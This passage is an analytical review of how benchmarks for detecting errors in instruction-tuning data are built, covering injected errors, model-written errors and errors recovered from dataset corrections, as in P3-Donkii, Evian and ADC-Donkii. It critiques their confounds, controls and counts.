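Natural truncation differs from injected truncation. A preprocessing limit shortens only the prompts that exceed it, and cuts them all to exactly that limit. P3-Donkii's models accept at most 512 tokens of input, so a naturally truncated prompt would be 512 tokens long. P3-Donkii's prompts average 118 words, and halving an average prompt to inject an error leaves 59 words. A detector that flags unusually short prompts would therefore do well on the injected errors but miss all the natural ones.

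A more faithful method would take tasks with long prompts and run the real preprocessing with a lower limit. To ensure that the result is an error, a program can instead delete the passage that the answer depends on. This is simple in question-answering tasks where the output is copied from the text, because the program can find and remove the sentence that contains the answer. *When2Call* (Ross et al.) uses a similar approach, removing a detail that a tool requires. Such deletions don't necessarily leave a broken sentence at the end, so the detector has to compare the question with the text.

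### Outputs from a weaker model

For the fourth type of error, the researchers replaced the recorded output with Llama-7B's answer to the same prompt. Llama-7B is a small model that Meta released in 2023. Of the four rules, this one produces errors closest to natural bad writing, because a weak model can misunderstand the question, invent a fact or drift off the subject, and its failures can vary from one output to the next.

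But a weak model's outputs are sometimes correct. On a balanced yes/no task, guessing is right half the time. The published rule does not include a check of whether the new output is wrong, so outputs are labeled as errors because they came from the weak model, even when they are correct. In some tasks the new output may even be better than the original, because the recorded outputs in P3 come from older datasets and can be terse or clumsy after conversion.

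Correct Llama outputs are a bigger problem than unchanged swaps. An unchanged swap is identical to a clean instance, so it gives no detector an advantage. But a correct answer from Llama may be worded differently from the dataset's outputs. P3's outputs average nine words, and Llama-7B had no instruction tuning, so it may well continue past the answer or add an explanation. Where the dataset has "No", the model might write "No, they are not the same." A detector that responds to length or wording could flag this correct answer, and the test would count it as a detected error.

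Suppose that 30% of the replacement outputs are correct. A detector that finds only real errors would have an expected average precision of at most 0.90, while a worse detector that recognises Llama's style could reach 1 and so score higher on the test set.

Style can also make injected errors harder to detect. Language models tend to generate text that other language models find probable, so a fluent but false answer from Llama may receive a higher probability than a correct answer that a person wrote in an unusual way. A ranking by perplexity could then place the injected error as less suspect than the clean instance. Which effect is stronger probably varies by task.

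Some of these problems are easy to reduce in tasks with a fixed list of answers. A program can shorten each Llama output to one of the permitted answers and discard it if it matches the original. This removes both Llama's style and the outputs that happen to be correct. For longer outputs, a person or a stronger model has to judge whether the replacement is wrong. It may then be simpler to ask a capable model to write a specific error from the start, though that method has its own risks.

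### Separating errors from traces of the rule

Length and style can also mislead on natural data. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several measures of data quality on 12 tasks. The measures use gradients, which describe how training on a batch of examples would change the model, so they judge batches rather than single examples. The researchers damaged data by shuffling the labels or mismatching the content, and in a separate condition they changed only the format of the answers.

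Effective rank measures how many independent directions the change is spread over. On the deliberately damaged data, its chance of ranking a clean batch above a damaged one was between 0.42 and 0.59 in three models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On a small collection of natural data, it perfectly separated the original version from the cleaned one, because it tracked response length, which happened to differ between the versions. Testing only on that collection would have made effective rank appear to be the best measure.

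Another measure compares a batch with correct data from the same task. When Gan and colleagues tested it on each kind of change separately, it detected the change of format almost perfectly but hardly detected the wrong answers. It had seemed to work well on the damaged data because it reached 0.79 over all three kinds of change in the smallest model. In a further test, they added irrelevant sentences to the inputs and left the answers correct. This harmless change moved the score more than reversing half the labels did.

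They recommend measuring separately how well a method detects changes in meaning. P3-Donkii allows this only in part, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues report one score for truncated prompts and another for all output errors, whether emptied, weaker or swapped. Emptied outputs make up about half of the output errors, so a detector could score high on that group and still miss most of the swaps. A test set should record which rule produced each error, so that users can calculate a score for every rule.

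The tests with changed formats and irrelevant sentences suggest a further safeguard, which is to include clean instances that have the same traces as the injected errors. For each rule, the clean set can include such instances, for example correct outputs from Llama or shortened prompts that still contain everything needed for the answer. If the injected errors include empty outputs, the clean set should include some prompts for which an empty output is correct, such as a request to list the people named in a text that names nobody. A detector that responds only to the traces will flag these clean instances too, which will lower its precision.

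### Choosing error types with a detector

The search for real errors may also have biased P3-Donkii. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found their error types in tasks with high perplexity, and perplexity is also one of the detectors they test. Problems that don't raise perplexity had little chance of reaching the top 20.

Emptied outputs illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the end marker of an empty output has a probability of 0.001 in the first epoch and 0.99 in each of the next nine, because the model has learned the pattern. Perplexity for a single token is 1 divided by its probability, so the average over ten epochs is (1,000 + 9 × 1.01) / 10, or about 101. A correct output whose tokens always have a probability of 0.7 has a perplexity of only 1.43. Perplexity therefore ranks the empty output far above the correct one because the first epoch accounts for nearly all of the average.

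Average probability reverses the order. The empty output has a mean of 0.89 and the correct output 0.70, so the correct one looks more suspect. If the researchers had searched P3 with this score, they might have read different tasks and written different rules. This may also explain how searching P3 with perplexity turned up emptied tasks even though a model can learn them.

A stronger version of the same bias appears in older data. One correction of CoNLL-2003, a set of news reports with labelled names, used a detector called Projection Ensemble, which combines the predictions of 17 simple classifiers, and fixed the labels that it flagged. Klie and colleagues later tested this detector and 15 others on the resulting errors. Among the unambiguous errors that fewer than four of the 16 methods found, Projection Ensemble found 65%, and no other method found more than 17%. Part of this lead may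 come from Projection Ensemble being a better detector of such errors, but the test set was unlikely to include errors that it had originally missed. Still, its overall F1 score on this dataset, which combines precision and recall, was 0.25, while the best method had 0.32.

The bias in P3-Donkii should be milder. Perplexity influenced which types of error Weber-Genzel and colleagues injected, but they chose the tasks to damage at random, so a detector is not tested on instances it selected. They acknowledge the risk of bias but consider it minimal, because they found similar types of error in a purely manual analysis of Super-Natural Instructions.

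That reply is reasonable for incorrect outputs, the largest category in Super-Natural Instructions, but it doesn't help much with truncated prompts. For that dataset, the researchers examined only tasks where reviewers had changed at least one output, which excluded any task where reviewers had repaired only the prompts. They found no errors of the underspecified input type there. The evidence for this type comes from Alpaca instead. The manual analysis also found formatting errors, which none of P3-Donkii's four rules deliberately produces.

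Average probability scores higher than perplexity on the finished set, which is some evidence that perplexity did not gain an unfair advantage. But both measures use the same token probabilities, so the choice of error types could still favour detectors of this kind over others, such as a language model that reads and judges each instance.

An alternative is to read tasks drawn at random. This takes more work. If 5% of the tasks contain serious errors, 20 random tasks will include only one of them on average. A sensible compromise would be to choose some tasks by perplexity, some by a detector that works on a different principle, and some at random. If the random tasks contain types of error that neither detector ranked highly, those types should have their own injection rules.

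## Using language models as the source of errors

A language model told which error to make can write errors that a program can't, such as crediting a quotation to the wrong author or drawing a hasty conclusion from a photograph. A program can make simpler changes, such as swapping two outputs. In *FORMALRX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed rules with a language model on mathematical statements paired with translations into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. From the same 17,825 correct pairs, they made one set of errors with six rules, such as changing a constant or an exponent, and another by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to insert errors from a list of 28 types. They trained a detector on each set and tested both on further errors written by Claude. The detector trained on rule-made errors found 5% of the test errors, and the one trained on Claude's errors found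 84%. The test favours the second detector because its training and test errors came from the same process, but the first detector's low score still suggests that rule-made errors have little in common with subtler ones.

### How Evian writes its errors

*Evian* covers instruction data in which each prompt comes with an image. One language model, Qwen3-235B, damages the responses in three stages.

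1. **Analysis.** The model reads a response and gives two yes/no answers: whether it contains reasoning, and whether it contains outside knowledge such as names or historical facts.
2. **Choice of error.** If the response contains outside knowledge, a program picks a knowledge error with probability 0.8. Failing that, if the response contains reasoning, the program picks a reasoning error with probability 0.6. In all other cases it picks an error about what the image shows. A response with both knowledge and reasoning therefore has an 80% chance of a knowledge error, 12% of a reasoning error and 8% of an image error.
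3. **Rewriting.** The model receives an instruction for the chosen error and returns only the rewritten text.

Each group contains several error types, for a total of 14. The model chooses the most fitting type of knowledge or reasoning error, while the program picks the type of image error at random.

| Group | Types | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Wrong attribute, position or action; invented object; misidentified object | Call a cup a bowl |
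| Reasoning | Hasty conclusion, false cause, baseless prediction, flawed step, faulty analogy | Predict that a child stacking blocks will become a great architect |
| Knowledge | Wrong entity, historical context, definition or attribution | Put the Eiffel Tower in London |

The analysis stage keeps the model from being asked to corrupt a name in a response that has none. But the prompts contain only the text, not the image, so when the model has to add a plausible but absent object, it cannot check that the object is absent. If it adds a lamp to the description of a living room, the photograph may well show one, in which case the "damaged" response is still true.

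The 14 types don't include omissions, even though omissions are hard to find. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers inserted errors into reasoning about images and asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find them. Depending on the model, they detected 30–68% of omissions and 70–94% of contradictions.

### What separates Evian's clean and damaged samples

The benchmark has 50,000 clean samples and 250,000 damaged ones, from a pool of 500,000 samples in eight datasets. A sample counts as clean if SCALE, an earlier automatic filter, selected it. SCALE scores the quality of the image and text, their relevance and clarity, and how rare the task is. The researchers collected no new human annotations, so nobody confirmed that the clean samples were correct or that the damaged ones were wrong.

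Using SCALE also makes the two sets differ in more than their errors. The clean samples are the ones SCALE rated highly, while the damaged ones were made from randomly drawn samples. A detector that rates samples similarly to SCALE could partly separate the two sets even without the inserted errors. Damaging half of the highly rated samples and keeping the other half as the clean set would have avoided this.

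Evian's own detector splits each response into descriptions of the image, inferences and factual claims. It scores image consistency, reasoning and factual accuracy from 1 to 5 and averages the three. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.86, which means that a randomly chosen clean sample scores higher than a randomly chosen damaged one about 86% of the time. The scoring rules complicate this result. A response with no inferences gets 2 for reasoning, and one with no factual claims gets 2 for facts, which is also the most that a response with a major factual error can get. Three invented responses show the effect:

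| Response | Reasoning | Facts | Image | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description only | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
| The same, plus a badly wrong fact | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
| The same, plus a sound inference and a correct fact | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |

The score can't distinguish a plain, accurate description from one with a serious factual error. The damaged samples cluster around 3.0, which is also where plain descriptions would fall. Some of the 0.86 may therefore reflect how detailed a response is, especially if SCALE favoured fuller responses.

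The researchers also fine-tuned a small model on the 10,000 samples that each method ranked highest. The model averaged 70.2 over six benchmarks with Evian's selection, 67.4 with SCALE's, 63.2 with a random selection and 63.8 with all 300,000 samples. Evian's selection evidently avoided much of the damage, but the researchers had deliberately damaged five sixths of this pool. Training on all 300,000 samples before any damage gave an average of 70.1, so Evian's advantage over using the full pool nearly disappeared. The Evian-selected model has identical scores on every benchmark in both comparisons, so the researchers seem to have reused one model instead of selecting again from the undamaged data.

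### Style as a shortcut, and the rewriting control

Only the damaged responses passed through the rewriting model, so any pattern that model introduces marks them as damaged. Some of these patterns come from the instructions. Evian's prompt instructs the model to use words like "so" or "therefore" for a hasty conclusion, and "because" or "leading to" for a false cause. A program might find many of the reasoning errors just by counting those words.

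Length can also reveal which answers contain errors. *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used models to insert errors into answers, creating bad examples for preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Answers with inserted hallucinations were often noticeably shorter. A further complication in Evian is that Qwen3-235B wrote the errors and also helps to find them, because the detector uses it to split up the responses.

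A rewriting control, which Evian lacks, separates the effect of the errors from the effect of the rewriting. The same model also rewrites some clean instances in the same format, without adding an error. Suppose a detector flags 10% of the untouched clean instances, 55% of the rewritten clean ones and 70% of those with injected errors. The first and last groups differ by 60 percentage points, of which 45 come from the rewriting and only 15 from the errors. Without the control, a reader could attribute the whole gap to the errors.

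*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses a similar design for a different purpose. It tests how well models recover from changes made to their reasoning, including harmless ones, such as a paraphrase, and harmful ones, such as a wrong step.

The harmless rewrite should change about as much text as the error does. If the error changes "cup" to "bowl", a suitable control changes "sofa" to "couch". Paraphrasing the whole response would change far more. If the error adds a hasty conclusion introduced by "therefore", the control should add a sound conclusion introduced the same way. Someone still has to check the controls, because the model may introduce an error by accident. Generating them takes little compute. Evian's whole pipeline processed 300,000 samples in about 28 hours on eight GPUs, so 50,000 control rewrites would take less than five hours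 at that rate.

A stricter control is to repair the damaged instance. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that includes grammatical errors, advises contributors to correct a faulty sentence and test the model again. If the model still reports an error, it may have been reacting to something else. For instruction data, a person could put the right fact back into a rewritten response and leave the rest of the new wording alone. The two versions then differ only in the error, so any difference in score must come from the error.

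Test-set builders can also limit how much the model rewrites by having it return only the words to replace and their replacement, and letting a program make the change. The new words may still have a recognisable style, but the rest of the response stays unchanged.

### Checking that the intended error is there

A model told to make an error may leave the answer correct, add a different error, or damage a response that was already wrong. Whoever checks the result should see both the original and the altered response, as Donkii's annotators did.

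Rao and colleagues had two other models judge whether answers contained a given type of error before and after injection. The table gives the number of answers with the error, in thousands:

| Judge | Requested error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Hallucination | 6.5 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Logic | 11.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Correctness | 12.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Hallucination | 8.6 | 47.0 |
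| Llama-3.1-70B | Logic | 9.9 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Correctness | 10.3 | 38.9 |

The source data has about 64,000 prompts. If every count covers all of them, the judges did not find the requested error in between 26% and 39% of the rewritten answers. A test set that labelled every rewrite as an error would then contain thousands of doubtful labels. The counts before injection measure how often the judges reported an error that nobody had inserted. Some of those reports will be false alarms, and others will be real mistakes in the original answers.

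The instruction can also set how serious the error should be. Rao and colleagues asked for four levels and had Qwen2.5-72B rate the quality of the answers. Answers with minor, moderate and major errors averaged 7.30, 7.05 and 6.51, while those with critical errors averaged 3.46. The unmodified bad examples in the source data averaged 6.87, so this judge's ratings dropped sharply only when an answer was almost entirely wrong. A test set should record the requested level, since a detector that catches critical errors may still miss minor ones.

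Wang and colleagues first discarded every damaged statement that Lean could not compile, since a compiler would catch those errors anyway. This left 56,673 of about 70,000. Claude Sonnet 4 then compared each remaining statement with the original and assigned an error type again, and 52,521 passed. In a manual check of 200 statements, 196 (98%) were correctly labelled, which is compatible with a true share of roughly 95% to 99%.

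I would not treat the 98% as settled, because a separate study gave a less favourable result. Experts accepted only 188 of 240 injections (78%), though they also judged whether the chosen type of error suited the statement. The order of the checks might explain part of the gap. But if those 240 had already compiled, the relabelling could not explain all of it, because it removed only 7% of the compiled statements. Even if all of those were bad, removing them would raise the share of good injections only to about 84%. Where two experts judged the same injection, they agreed in 32 of 38 cases.

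The same model wrote the errors and relabelled them, so it could make the same misjudgement twice. A different model is a better checker, and people should read a random sample of the responses it accepts and rejects. If a person confirms that a failed injection left a response correct, the rewritten response can go in the rewriting control.

### Learning to make errors from real ones

A prompt specifies what kind of error a model should make, but not which errors are common in real data. In *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on errors that people had marked in 12 real datasets, including flight records, film listings and survey answers. Their system, TableEG, works on tables, not on instruction data. The model receives part of a clean table and returns the position of a cell, an error type and a wrong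 value. The user sets the error rate and the mix of types.

An older rule-based tool changed the film title "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" and the running time "142 min" to "142 mix". TableEG changed them to "The Truman Show" and "521 min", which look more like mistakes a person would make. On the TableEG paper's measure of similarity to real errors, TableEG scored 78%, GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning 50%, and the rule-based tool 49%. The measure relies on TableEG's own internal representation of the text, so it may favour TableEG.

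A more useful test is whether detectors score similarly on generated and real errors. Liu and colleagues ran three existing detectors on four datasets. The table gives the F1 scores for generated errors first and real errors second.

| Dataset | Raha | Holistic | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Movie | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Company | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
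| Marketing | 0.59 / 0.36 | did not finish | 0.06 / 0.08 |

Most pairs are fairly close, but on the marketing data Raha scores much higher on generated errors than on real ones. The figure of 0.81 for real flight errors is probably a mistake, since it is too low for the reported precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.94. The detectors rank in the same order on generated and real errors in every dataset. Generated errors would therefore have been enough to identify the best detector here, which was easy because Raha was so far ahead, but not to predict its score.

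Liu and colleagues also list all four datasets among those used to train TableEG, so the table doesn't show whether the agreement extends to new data. Adapting the method to instruction-tuning data would require real errors to train on. Alpaca could supply some, since a community clean-up found errors in it.

Another test of realism is whether an injector can produce the mistakes that a model really makes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) applied this test to multiplication. The researchers took 100 solutions with calculation errors, cut each off just before the first wrong step and drew 10,000 faulty steps from their injector. Nearly all the real mistakes appeared at least once. This requirement is modest for arithmetic, where a wrong step often differs from the correct one by only a digit or two, but would be much harder to meet for essays.

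### Mistakes that models make unprompted

Language models also make mistakes without being told to. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that deliberate mistakes cannot test error detection in realistic settings. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, has 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that meets several requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question rests on a false premise. About 650 contain errors (62% of GPT-4's responses and 81% of Llama 2's).

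Kamoi and colleagues collected errors that models made without being told to, but they chose tasks on which failure was likely and which people could mark objectively. The error rates and the mix of errors are therefore a poor guide to ordinary instruction data. The benchmark's main strength is its labels. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours on them, or six minutes per response, and a second person verified each label.

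The detectors of the time did badly. On GPT-4's responses, the same version of GPT-4 found 48% of the errors in the mathematics task, 12% in the false-premise task and 7% in the claim-checking task, while experts found between 82% and 96%. These results are now dated. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* reports that reasoning models do far better than GPT-4 on BIG-Bench Mistake, another collection of unprompted errors. A model with only 14 billion parameters located the error in 57% to 92% of cases, depending on the task. That benchmark uses artificial puzzles such as sorting words, so the improvement may not carry over fully to ReaLMistake.

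*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of model-written mathematics that includes both errors models were asked to make and errors they made unprompted. It has 2,000 correct questions and 2,000 wrong ones, with 500 for each of four types of error: unclear expression, missing conditions, contradictions and unrealistic situations. Three language models wrote the wrong questions from prompts that asked for these errors. One example in the prompts gives only the ratio of a rectangle's sides and asks for its area.

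Other examples show why someone has to check what such prompts produce. One asks how many passengers are on a train with ten carriages that hold an average of 32.5 each. It is meant to illustrate an impossible fraction of a person, but an average can be fractional, and the total is 325. Another adds a car's colour and number plate to a question about distance. The question is still solvable, so a correct answer would not be an error under the rule that an output is judged as a response to its prompt.

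The wrong answers came from three models of different strengths, which solved new questions. Of their 2,000 answers, 610 were wrong (317 in logic, 232 in calculation and 61 in expression). This resembles replacing outputs with a weaker model's, except that people checked whether each answer was wrong. Thirty graduate students and ten reviewers labelled the questions and answers over two months, which cost about $50,000. The benchmark pairs answers only with correct questions. Donkii's scores need an output, so they could be applied to these answers but not to the wrong questions.

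Liang and colleagues tested 14 language models and concluded that errors are easier to detect in answers than in questions, because accuracy was higher on answers. But most of the answers are correct. On the simpler half of the answer data, a detector that called everything correct would be right 80% of the time, and only three of the 14 models did better. ("Half" is approximate: it is 800 of the 2,000 answers.)

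The order reverses when F1 is calculated for the errors themselves. Averaged over three of the models, it was 68 out of 100 for questions and 43 for answers. Neither result is impressive, since flagging every item would score about 67 on the full set of questions and 47 on the full set of answers. The gap between questions and answers fits the view that errors a model was asked to make are easier to find than errors it made unprompted. It doesn't prove this, because faulty questions and faulty solutions are different kinds of error. The 14 models, which included o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2025 or earlier, and today's strongest models would probably do better.

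## Collecting errors that arose while datasets were made

When curators correct a dataset and both versions are available, comparing them can reveal natural errors. But curators also tidy punctuation, reword clumsy requests and update old answers, so a person still has to decide which changes removed an error.

Both parts of Donkii with natural errors start from such differences. SNI-Donkii uses the review history of Super-Natural Instructions, and ADC-Donkii uses a community project that cleaned Alpaca.

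### Super-Natural Instructions before and after review

Many researchers contributed to the 1,616 tasks of Super-Natural Instructions. They uploaded them to GitHub, a site that keeps every version of a file, and reviewed one another's work there. Weber-Genzel and colleagues turned this history into marked errors in four steps:

1. They downloaded the first uploaded version and the current version of each task, which worked for 1,613 tasks.
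2. They kept the 455 tasks in which the output of at least one instance had changed.
3. Two of the researchers and a master's student compared the two versions of each task, looking at the instances that differed. Nobody told them which version was older. They kept a task only if all three agreed that at least 90% of the changed instances contained an error, which left 17 tasks.
4. From each of the 17, they put up to 64 changed instances from the oldest version into the error set and 64 instances from the newest version into the clean set.

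They chose 64 because earlier work on Super-Natural Instructions had found that more instances per task did not improve performance further. Seventeen tasks with 64 instances each give the 1,088 clean instances. The error set has 585 because some tasks had fewer than 64 changed instances.

A few tasks had almost no errors. For noise, Weber-Genzel and colleagues report two errors and a random baseline of 3.0%, which is the share of errors in a set of 2 errors and 64 clean instances. These two errors therefore seem to be all that one task contributed. By the same reasoning, two other tasks supplied three errors between them. Most of the clean instances in these tasks were never wrong, so they have no faulty counterpart in the error set.

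In P3-Donkii, the model probably trains on faulty and correct instances of the same task together. If the first upload of a task had every label reversed, a detector's score on that task would therefore not show how well the detector finds a reversal that nobody has corrected yet.

### What the drop from 455 tasks to 17 means

Only 3.7% of the tasks with a changed output passed the third step. Most changed instances are therefore not clear errors under a strict rule, and a test set that marked them all as errors would have mostly wrong labels.

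The other 438 tasks may also have contained errors before review, because the 90% rule applies only to the changed instances. If the reviewers corrected 50 wrong answers in a task and also changed the capitalisation of 150 right ones, errors make up only 25% of the changes and the task fails. If they changed two answers in a task with thousands of instances and both were wrong, the task passes. The rule therefore selects tasks in which nearly all the changes corrected errors, and these aren't necessarily the tasks with the most errors.

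Weber-Genzel and colleagues don't report why the 438 tasks failed. Some probably had only cosmetic changes, some mixed cosmetic changes with real corrections, and on others the annotators may have disagreed. The 17 tasks are about 1% of the collection, which is best read as a minimum for the share of tasks that had serious errors when they first went online.

Judging changed instances one at a time would recover errors from the mixed tasks, but with twenty instances from each of 455 tasks, annotators would have to make 9,100 comparisons instead of 455 judgments of whole tasks. A program could reduce the work by first discarding every change that affects only capitals, spaces or punctuation. It would also discard some real formatting errors, such as the missing spaces in "togotothe", so someone should check a sample of what it removes.

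### Alpaca and its cleaned version

Volunteers corrected Alpaca, partly by hand and partly with fixed rules, in a project called AlpacaDataCleaned. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 Alpaca instances that were missing from the cleaned version. They paired each with its closest match in that version according to BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight.

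The result of this search depends on why the instance disappeared. If the volunteers only corrected its output, the closest match is probably the same instance with the right answer. If they deleted it, the closest match is a different instance that happens to use similar words. In one example from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, a request for two deserts in the Sahara is paired with a request to identify a bird from an image. The outputs name the Great Western Erg and the Western Great Egret, respectively. The desert instance is the better of the two because a text-only model cannot see the bird.

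The good and bad instances in a pair like this differ in subject, length and kind of request as well as in quality, while the two versions of a task in SNI-Donkii are much more alike. A detector that rates questions about birds as unusual would therefore get some credit in ADC-Donkii for responding to the subject rather than the error.

Three of the researchers judged each pair independently, without knowing which instance came from which version, and then discussed it. If all three agreed that one instance was clearly preferable because the other contained an error, the preferred instance went into the clean set and the other into the error set. All remaining instances from both versions went into the unlabelled set.

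Hiding the source of each version keeps annotators from trusting the cleaned one by default and lets them find cases where it is worse. The source of some instances is still easy to guess, though. Anyone who has worked with Alpaca will suspect that a prompt with a stray "No input required" comes from the original.

### Why there are more clean instances than errors

By this procedure, each pair with a clear winner adds one instance to each set, so the two sets should be the same size, but the error set has 146 instances and the clean set has 173. The first version of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' paper, from September 2023, has the same counts, and neither version explains the difference.

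Repeated matches could make the error set and the clean set different sizes. The 300 Alpaca instances are all different, but several can have the same closest match. For example, if a cleaned instance with a wrong average is the closest match for three Alpaca instances and is judged worse than all of them, the error set gains one instance and the clean set gains three. If one good cleaned instance is judged better than several bad ones from Alpaca, the error set gains more instances than the clean set.

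If this is the whole explanation, the surplus of 27 clean instances means that cleaned instances that had already lost a comparison lost again 27 times. The cleaned version must then have lost at least 28 of the 300 comparisons, which would suggest that the volunteers left a fair number of errors in place.

The random baselines for each category fit this account. For facts and mathematics, the baseline of 29.8% implies 33 clean instances and 14 errors. For noise, 48.4% implies 82 clean instances and 77 errors, and for tasks that need an image or a tool, 50.9% implies 28 and 29. The surplus of clean instances is largest for factual errors, which fixed rules are bad at catching. This evidence is indirect, and a bookkeeping error is still possible. For example, the baseline for the whole set is 45.1%, but 146 errors among 319 instances would give 45.8%.

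Other counts for Donkii disagree by more. The published table's counts for ADC-Donkii add up to 48,744 instances, but a set built from all of Alpaca and its cleaned version should be larger than Alpaca alone, which has about 52,000. MaiNLP, the Munich research group that made Donkii, lists about 53,600 rows for the released ADC-Donkii. SNI-Donkii has 103,456 instances in the published table and about 67,400 rows in the release. Only the part with injected errors has matching counts. Anyone who uses the natural parts should calculate the random baseline from the numbers of errors and clean instances in the files.

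### Discussion instead of a vote

Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose discussion over a majority vote because they found errors in instruction data hard to spot. Even experts sometimes missed a crucial detail at first, then revised their labels during the discussion.

A small calculation shows why this suits errors that are hard to notice but easy to confirm, such as 34 / 5 = 6.4. Suppose each of three annotators independently notices such an error with probability 0.6. A majority notices it with probability

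$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.65$$

and all three notice it with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. In a discussion, one person who has seen the error can show it to the others, and the chance that at least one has seen it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. A strict rule of unanimity would throw away most of these errors if the annotators merely voted, but not if they talk first.

The advantage disappears when annotators have no fact to confirm. For example, if they disagree about whether a prompt is too vague, the outcome of their discussion may depend only on who argues most persuasively.

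Discussion also makes it impossible to measure agreement in the usual way, which requires independent judgements. All three annotators agree on every pair in ADC-Donkii because the researchers dropped the pairs on which they still disagreed. Researchers could calculate agreement from the individual labels given before the discussion, but those labels reflect first impressions, including details that someone missed, so the result would probably understate the quality of the final labels.

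To solve this, three other people could judge and discuss 50 of the same pairs without seeing the first group's decisions. The agreement between the two groups would measure how much the final labels depend on who judged the pairs. This would take a sixth of the work done on the original 300 pairs.

### What the corrections leave out

The change history doesn't record errors that the curators never noticed, and how many they missed depends on who looked. According to ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects, AlpacaDataCleaned has had 175 recorded changes from 11 people, and its founder, Gene Ruebsamen, made 119 of them. A single change can affect one instance or thousands, so these numbers don't measure how much work each person did, but they suggest that the community version of Alpaca mainly reflects what a few people considered worth fixing.

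Curators also find the kinds of error they search for. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* lists the problems that the project set out to fix. The first is requests that point to a web page, such as a link to a BBC article, for which the generating model made up a summary. The list also includes requests for images, outputs of "N/A", inconsistent ways of marking an empty input, and wrong answers. In ADC-Donkii, 106 of the 146 errors are either noise or tasks that need another modality or a tool, and a search for web addresses, the word "image" or "no input" will turn up errors of these kinds. The mix of errors in ADC-Donkii therefore doesn't show how common each kind is in Alpaca.

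A detector that applies the volunteers' fixed rules will find the same errors again. The set contains few errors that a person could discover only by checking a claim against an encyclopedia, and those are the errors that would justify a more expensive detector.

Some errors are missing from the record because they were fixed before it began. For example, if a contributor to Super-Natural Instructions corrected a mistake before uploading a task, the faulty version was never recorded.

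Conversely, a difference between the original and curated versions may not indicate an error. One edit to Alpaca changed a request that misspelled "construction" as "construciton", which hardly matters to a model trained on a lot of misspelled text. Other differences arise because the world has changed, as when a curator updates the name of a head of government that was right when the output was written. Annotators remove such cases when they compare the two versions, and the rules on leniency and subjective preference encourage them to discard a pair when in doubt. In ADC-Donkii, up to 127 of the 300 pairs had no clear winner, assuming that each decided pair added at most one clean instance.

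The cleaned version also changes over time. The AlpacaDataCleaned project had its latest update in March 2026, two years after Donkii appeared at a workshop, so anyone repeating the procedure today will start from different data. A test set made this way should record the exact version of both datasets.

To find errors the curators missed, someone has to read instances the curators left unchanged. If a person checks 300 of these at random and finds errors in 15, the error rate among unchanged instances is about 5%, with a plausible range of 3% to 8%. If most of the 15 are wrong facts while most of the errors the curators marked are stray fragments, the test set needs more wrong facts from another source.

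### Putting rejected labels back

Injected errors are artificial but fully controllable, while corrections provide real errors in whatever number and mix the curators left. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, combine some of the advantages of both. They take a finished classification dataset for which the individual annotators' labels are still available and replace some of the final labels with rejected ones. The errors are therefore human mistakes, and the researcher chooses how many to include.

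Take a word in a tweet that experts have labelled an adverb. Five crowdworkers labelled the same word: Ana, Ben and Chloe chose adjective, Dev chose adverb and Eva chose noun. (The workers are invented.) Chong and colleagues describe three ways of choosing the error:

| Method | What happens to the word | Mistake it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenting label | It gets a randomly chosen label that disagrees with the experts, so adjective or noun | A slip that quality control failed to catch |
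| Dissenting worker | If the program picks Eva, the word becomes a noun, and all of Eva's other disagreements with the experts return too | One badly trained annotator |
| Crowd majority | It becomes an adjective, because most workers chose that | A hard case that most people get wrong |

With dissenting workers, the program keeps adding workers until the dataset reaches the desired error rate. Each worker's errors resemble one another, as they would in a real project.

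Klie and colleagues also used disagreement, but they marked a word as an error whenever two annotators differed. Chong and colleagues need a label that is more trustworthy than the one they put back. For the tweets, they had labels from 17 experts. For SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, they had only five crowdworkers' labels per pair and no record of who gave which. To imitate a dissenting worker, they used the minority label wherever the five had split three to two. Such a split is weak evidence of an error, and some of the "errors" in this set are probably valid labels that fewer workers chose.

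### Do these errors resemble real ones?

Chong and colleagues tested realism by looking at how a model reacts to each kind of error. They fine-tuned a language model on data with errors and recorded its loss on each label, which is −ln *p* when the model gives the label probability *p*. They then measured how far the losses on wrong labels lie from the losses on clean ones, using the Wasserstein distance. For two equally large groups, this means sorting both and averaging the gaps:

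$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}\right|$$

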